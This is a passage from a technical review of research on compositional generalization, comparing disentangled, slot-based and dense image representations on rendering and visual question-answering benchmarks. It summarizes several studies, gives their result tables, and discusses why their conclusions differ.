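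A network can fail on new combinations of attributes even when its input separates them perfectly, so a poor encoder isn't always the cause. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. Their network received the horizontal and vertical positions of a blurred dot through separate inputs and had to draw the dot. Training left out every dot in a central square, though each horizontal and vertical position occurred elsewhere. When asked for a dot inside the square, the network typically drew several, blending memorized training images that shared one of the two coordinates. Inside the network, the effects of the two coordinates became less orthogonal from layer to layer.

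Two remedies worked. The first turned each coordinate into a picture-sized pattern before combining them, with a penalty that kept the patterns simple. The second added training pictures of stripes, each showing one coordinate alone. A network trained only on stripes drew crosses in places it had never seen, and a small number of dots then taught it to keep only the intersection. For pictures *N* pixels wide, the number of training pictures needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew as *N*³ with dots alone and as *N* with stripes added.

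Liang and colleagues stress that this is a toy task, but it shows that a separated code is not sufficient. Such a code may still be necessary. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) starts with a classifier that generalises to unseen combinations and derives that its internal code must be linear and orthogonal.

### Learning from fewer examples

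The evidence that attribute codes reduce the number of labels later tasks need is weak. Locatello and colleagues could not confirm this benefit in 2019. The newer scores of Chi and colleagues measure what share of its best accuracy a classifier keeps when it has few labels, so a method whose best accuracy is low could still score well. All the methods they compared were designed to disentangle, so the comparison can't show that separated codes work better than ordinary ones.

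An ablation in *Disentangled World Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence. The model pretrains on videos with distracting colours and then helps a simulated robot learn a new movement. The robot learned more slowly without the disentanglement constraint. The published comparison covers only one transfer, from walking to running with a different body.

### Slots and small answering models

Researchers usually judge object codes by how well a model finds the objects in a picture, which doesn't show whether the codes are useful for later tasks. Several studies therefore test the codes with visual question answering, in which a model uses a picture's code to answer a question such as "How many green objects are there?" These studies usually compare slots with a dense representation, which has one vector for every small patch of the picture. DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a very large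 image collection, produces such vectors, and the slot model DINOSAURv2 compresses them into slots, usually seven.

Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, trained 684 answering models on 15 kinds of representation. With a two-layer answering model, slots beat dense features on two of three rendered image datasets and on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. With five layers or more, dense features did almost as well, so they evidently contain the same information in a form that takes more computation to extract. Slots did not clearly need less training data, since eight times as many pictures cut the error of most representations by a similar 20 to 40 per cent. The single-vector representation from a variational autoencoder did far worse, even with a 20-layer answering model, eight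 times the pictures and five times the training steps.

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used a similar set-up to test new combinations of object properties. They trained on 80, 40 or 20 per cent of all possible objects and reserved another 20 per cent for the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the reserved objects in CLEVRTex, a collection of textured solids.

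| Objects seen in training | Dense, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Dense, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40 per cent | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20 per cent | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped most when the answering model was small or the training objects were less varied. The gains were much smaller on the other two collections, at most 1.6 points. Slots also needed fewer training pictures on these collections. On one of them, dense features overtook slots only with the larger answering model and all 40,000 training pictures.

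Kapl and colleagues also gave an answering model the true properties of every object, a code fully separated by object and by attribute. The model was almost perfect on the reserved objects after training on 80 per cent of the combinations, but struggled to reach 80 per cent accuracy after training on 20 per cent. As in the dot experiment, a model can fail to generalise even when the code it reads is perfect.

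### Lost in the Slots

The answering models in those studies were small and trained from scratch. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) replaced them with pretrained language models and reached the opposite conclusion about slots. They used four slot models: DINOSAURv2, FT-DINO and GLASS, which are built on DINOv2, and SPOT, which is built on the older DINOv1. They connected each slot model, and the dense features it is built on, to Phi-4, Vicuna and three sizes of Qwen2.5. A small network first learned to translate the picture's vectors into the language model's input format, then trained together with the language model on instructions about pictures.

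The table gives the results with Phi-4. RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate the object that a phrase describes. POPE tests whether it can detect if a named object is present, and CV-Bench tests how well it counts and judges spatial relations.

| Code | RefCOCO | POPE | CV-Bench | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense DINOv2 | 65.5 | 86.8 | 62.9 | 61.9 |
| FT-DINO slots | 43.9 | 82.5 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
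| GLASS slots | 39.3 | 81.6 | 57.3 | 53.4 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 31.0 | 81.8 | 57.8 | 53.7 |
| Dense DINOv1 | 46.2 | 80.2 | 58.4 | 54.4 |

On three of the four tests, slots built on DINOv2 did no better than dense features from its weaker predecessor. Larger language models widened the gap between dense features and slots. Moving from the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion one raised the RefCOCO score of dense DINOv2 from 59.3 to 69.5, but raised that of the slot model FT-DINO only from 35.7 to 41.4. However, with the smallest Qwen2.5, two slot models beat dense features on CV-Bench, and slots often did better on questions about depth and distance.

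Seven slots might be too few, so Dev and colleagues ran FT-DINO with 64 and 144. They also tried describing each object by the average of the DINOv2 vectors in its slot's region instead of by the slot's vector. The table gives scores with Vicuna on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and the percentage of objects whose category a linear predictor could identify from one vector.

| Number of slots | MME, slots | MME, averaged patches | Category, slots | Category, averaged patches |
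|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,436 | 1,614 | 49 | 61 |
| 64 | 1,433 | 1,584 | 66 | 75 |
| 144 | 1,453 | 1,600 | 69 | 78 |

More slots made categories easier to read from the slots but hardly improved the answers, and dense features scored 1,661 on MME. The number of slots is therefore not the main problem for FT-DINO. However, the photographs average fewer than ten objects, so 144 slots must mostly represent pieces of objects.

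The averaged patches are the more revealing test because they use the same regions as the slots, so their advantage must come from the way the slot model computes its vectors. The size of this advantage depends on the model. For DINOSAURv2 it was small, with the slots scoring 1,510 on MME and the averaged patches 1,537, and there was no difference in category. The regions also mattered, since averages over FT-DINO's more accurate regions gave better answers than averages over DINOSAURv2's.

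Averaged patches are still an object code, with one vector per region. Seven of these vectors closed most of the gap to dense features on MME but little of it on POPE, where they scored 83.0 and dense features scored 86.8. A poor result for today's slots is therefore no evidence against object factorization as a target. Slot models also lack properties that the theory requires. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) proves that object codes generalise to new combinations if the decoder has a suitable structure and the encoder consistently undoes the decoder. Standard slot training does not enforce that consistency.

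### Failures inside the language model

Dev and colleagues then asked whether dense features solve the binding problem. They used an object detector to find the things mentioned in a question and blacked out the rest of the picture. This raised the POPE score of Qwen-2.5-VL, a language model with its own vision network, from 78.7 to 81.9, and its CV-Bench score from 79.3 to 80.2. LLaVA-1.5, an older model of the same type, gained about one point on each benchmark. The scores rose because irrelevant objects had been interfering with the answers.

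To locate the interference, they encoded the original and the blacked-out picture separately and combined vectors from the two. With original vectors for the relevant objects and blacked-out vectors for the background, Qwen-2.5-VL scored 81.5 on POPE. The reverse combination, which removes background interference only from the encoding of the relevant objects, scored 79.1. Most of the gain thus came from keeping the original background vectors out of the language model's input, which suggests that the interference occurs mainly in the language model rather than the vision network.

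The POPE figures may overstate the effect. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, and a detector that leaves a region visible only when it finds the object reveals part of the answer. This objection applies less to CV-Bench, where the gains were about a point or less.

### Why the studies disagree

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, also joined slot models to pretrained language models with the same two-stage training, but they call slots competitive with dense DINOv2. Their scores are fairly similar to those in *Lost in the Slots*. With the language model Phi-2, DINOSAURv2 scored 53.2 on GQA and dense DINOv2 scored 57.8. On SugarCrepe, where the model must tell a correct caption from a subtly wrong one, the scores were 76.0 and 82.1. On photographs with unusual textures and backgrounds, which they count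 as a success for slots, the scores were 53.9 and 58.0, and a model given random noise instead of a picture scored 51.0.

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth credit slots for using 7 vectors where DINOv2 uses 196, while Dev and colleagues compare only the scores. Dev and colleagues also tested more slots, which did not close the gap, and included RefCOCO, where slots fall furthest behind.

The disagreement with Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues is more substantial, because the two codes rank in the opposite order on GQA. Their answering models chose from a short list of answers and had no prior training, and their slot models had trained on the same collection of pictures used for the questions. Dev and colleagues object that such a set-up is a weak test of generalisation. The study by Kapl and colleagues partly addresses the objection, since it tests unseen objects, though in rendered scenes of a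 familiar style. The size of the answering model probably explains most of the reversal. Slots make information about objects easier to read but discard some of it. A two-layer model gains more from the easier reading than it loses from the missing information, whereas a language model with billions of weights can read the dense features directly.

### Right answers from codes that are not separated

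Dense features, which are not divided into objects, get the best question-answering scores in *Lost in the Slots*, so high accuracy on this task does not require a factorized code. A small classifier trained with labelled masks predicted from two patch vectors whether the patches belonged to the same object, with 71 to 80 per cent accuracy. The features therefore contain information about the grouping, although no part of the code belongs to any one object.

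A correct answer doesn't show that a slot model used its slots as intended. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth measured how well the slots with the most influence on each answer covered the objects the question was about. Their best model answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly, but it scored only 13.9 when each correct answer was weighted by that coverage. On yes-or-no questions about imagined changes to a scene, a Phi-2 model that received noise instead of a picture did better than every model that received a picture.

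A model can pass the most natural test of separate parts, recombination, without having found the right parts. In *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models*, Wang, Anand and colleagues (2026) train a model to swap parts between the codes of two pictures so that a second network cannot tell the result from an unmixed one. Applied to videos of robots, the method produced new sequences of movements that helped a robot explore more of its surroundings. In a toy version, they scrambled three known factors and used the same kind of training to look for a better code. Before training, swapped samples were almost twice as far from the real data as real samples are. After training, their distance was within 3 per cent of that of real samples. But the mutual information gap, which measures how well the code separates the true factors, rose only from 0.06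 to 0.12.
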